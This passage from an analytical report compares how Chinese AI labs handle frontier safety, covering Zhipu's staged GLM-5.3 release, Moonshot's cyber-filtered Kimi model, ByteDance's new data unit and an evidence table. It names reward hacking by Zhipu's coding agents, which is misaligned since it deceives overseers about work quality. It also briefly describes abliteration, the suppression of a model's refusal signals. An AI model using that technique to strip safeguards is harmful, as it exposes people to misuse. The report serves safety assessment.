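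Zhipu also set the release date before it had the results. Inferential Gap would have preferred an open-ended delay and compares Zhipu unfavourably with Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that says each stage of its releases should depend on what it learned from the previous one. Two weeks may have been enough for Zhipu to find and fix the worst problems. But if the partners had found something serious on day 13, acting on it would have meant breaking a public promise, and we don't know whether Zhipu would have done so. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary barrier with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting flaws.

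The most important test is whether the model still refuses after someone has tampered with it. A technique called abliteration finds the internal signals that lead a model to refuse and suppresses them, which takes little compute and no retraining. When Zhipu announced the release, it didn't say whether its evaluations included such an attack. Its staff later endorsed this kind of testing in the framework they wrote with Concordia AI, which uses GLM-5.3 as an example, so Zhipu would have had good reason to mention the test if it had run it. If there was a 50% chance that Zhipu would run the test and not mention it, given that it ran it, then its silence lowers an initial 50% estimate that it ran the test to 33%.

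Separately, Zhipu disabled some features of its coding assistant in September after users reported that it was secretly uploading their entire code repositories to cloud servers overseas. This is a failure of privacy and product security, not of frontier safety. Reuters calls the company's statement a rare public disclosure of a security breach by a Chinese lab, but users found the fault, which suggests that Zhipu's own checks had missed it.

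Zhipu has done more in public about frontier risk than DeepSeek or Alibaba. Confidence in this is high because the dates of the launch and the release of the weights are on record. Zhipu probably ran safety evaluations in the two weeks between them. Confidence in this is moderate, because statements from the company and its staff match its published plan. It is unknown whether the evaluations were good enough to stop the release. Outside testers found the safeguards of the previous model, GLM-5.2, better than those of other open-weight models and weaker than those of closed American ones. The spending pledge should count for little until Zhipu shows some of the spending.

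### Moonshot's filtered model and ByteDance's new department

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice environments, whereas Zhipu had added such material. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified this. Filtering is harder for users to undo than refusal training, but the model's remaining cyber ability is still large. K3.1 Pro beat its predecessor on the test, so the filter slowed the growth in cyber ability without reversing it.

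The announcement came about a week after the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware. Moonshot must have filtered the data earlier, while training the model, so the draft rules can't be the whole reason. The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November, and said it aimed not to release open weights that would advance the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability. This aim is close to a release rule, and outsiders could hold Moonshot to it by comparing its next model with the best closed ones.

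ByteDance's change is organisational. Concordia AI listed the company's "new safety department" in an October headline, but the news dates from August, when TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a top-level unit under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. The unit grew out of a 2023 data team, and its reported work is to find, generate, clean and grade training data. This could improve safety, since Moonshot's filtering is also data work. But none of the reported duties involves testing for dangerous capabilities, so the department's name is not enough evidence that ByteDance has a frontier safety team.

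### The three companies side by side

In the table, "shown" means that outsiders can inspect the evidence, such as a document, a test result or a release date, whether or not it reflects well on the company. "Claimed" means that the only evidence is a statement by the company or an unnamed person. "Unknown" means that there is neither kind of evidence.

| Evidence | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
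| Safety results for a model | Shown for R1, months after the weights; unknown for V4 | Shown for Qwen2, on harmful content | Claimed for GLM-5.3, without results |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Claimed by one anonymous source | Unknown | Shown for cyber ability; unknown for biology and loss of control |
| Rules for stopping a release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safeguards in the weights | Shown to be weak | Shown to be uneven | Shown to be better than other open models' and weaker than closed American ones' (GLM-5.2) |
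| Safeguards on the hosted service | Claimed | Guard models shown; their use on Alibaba's own services unknown | Claimed |
| Staged release for safety reasons | Unknown | Unknown | Shown |
| Testing by outsiders before the weights came out | Unknown | Unknown | Claimed, with unnamed partners |
| Safety staff and spending | Unknown | Team claimed; spending unknown | Team and spending claimed |
| Reports of its own agents misbehaving | Shown | Shown | Shown, for reward hacking by coding agents |
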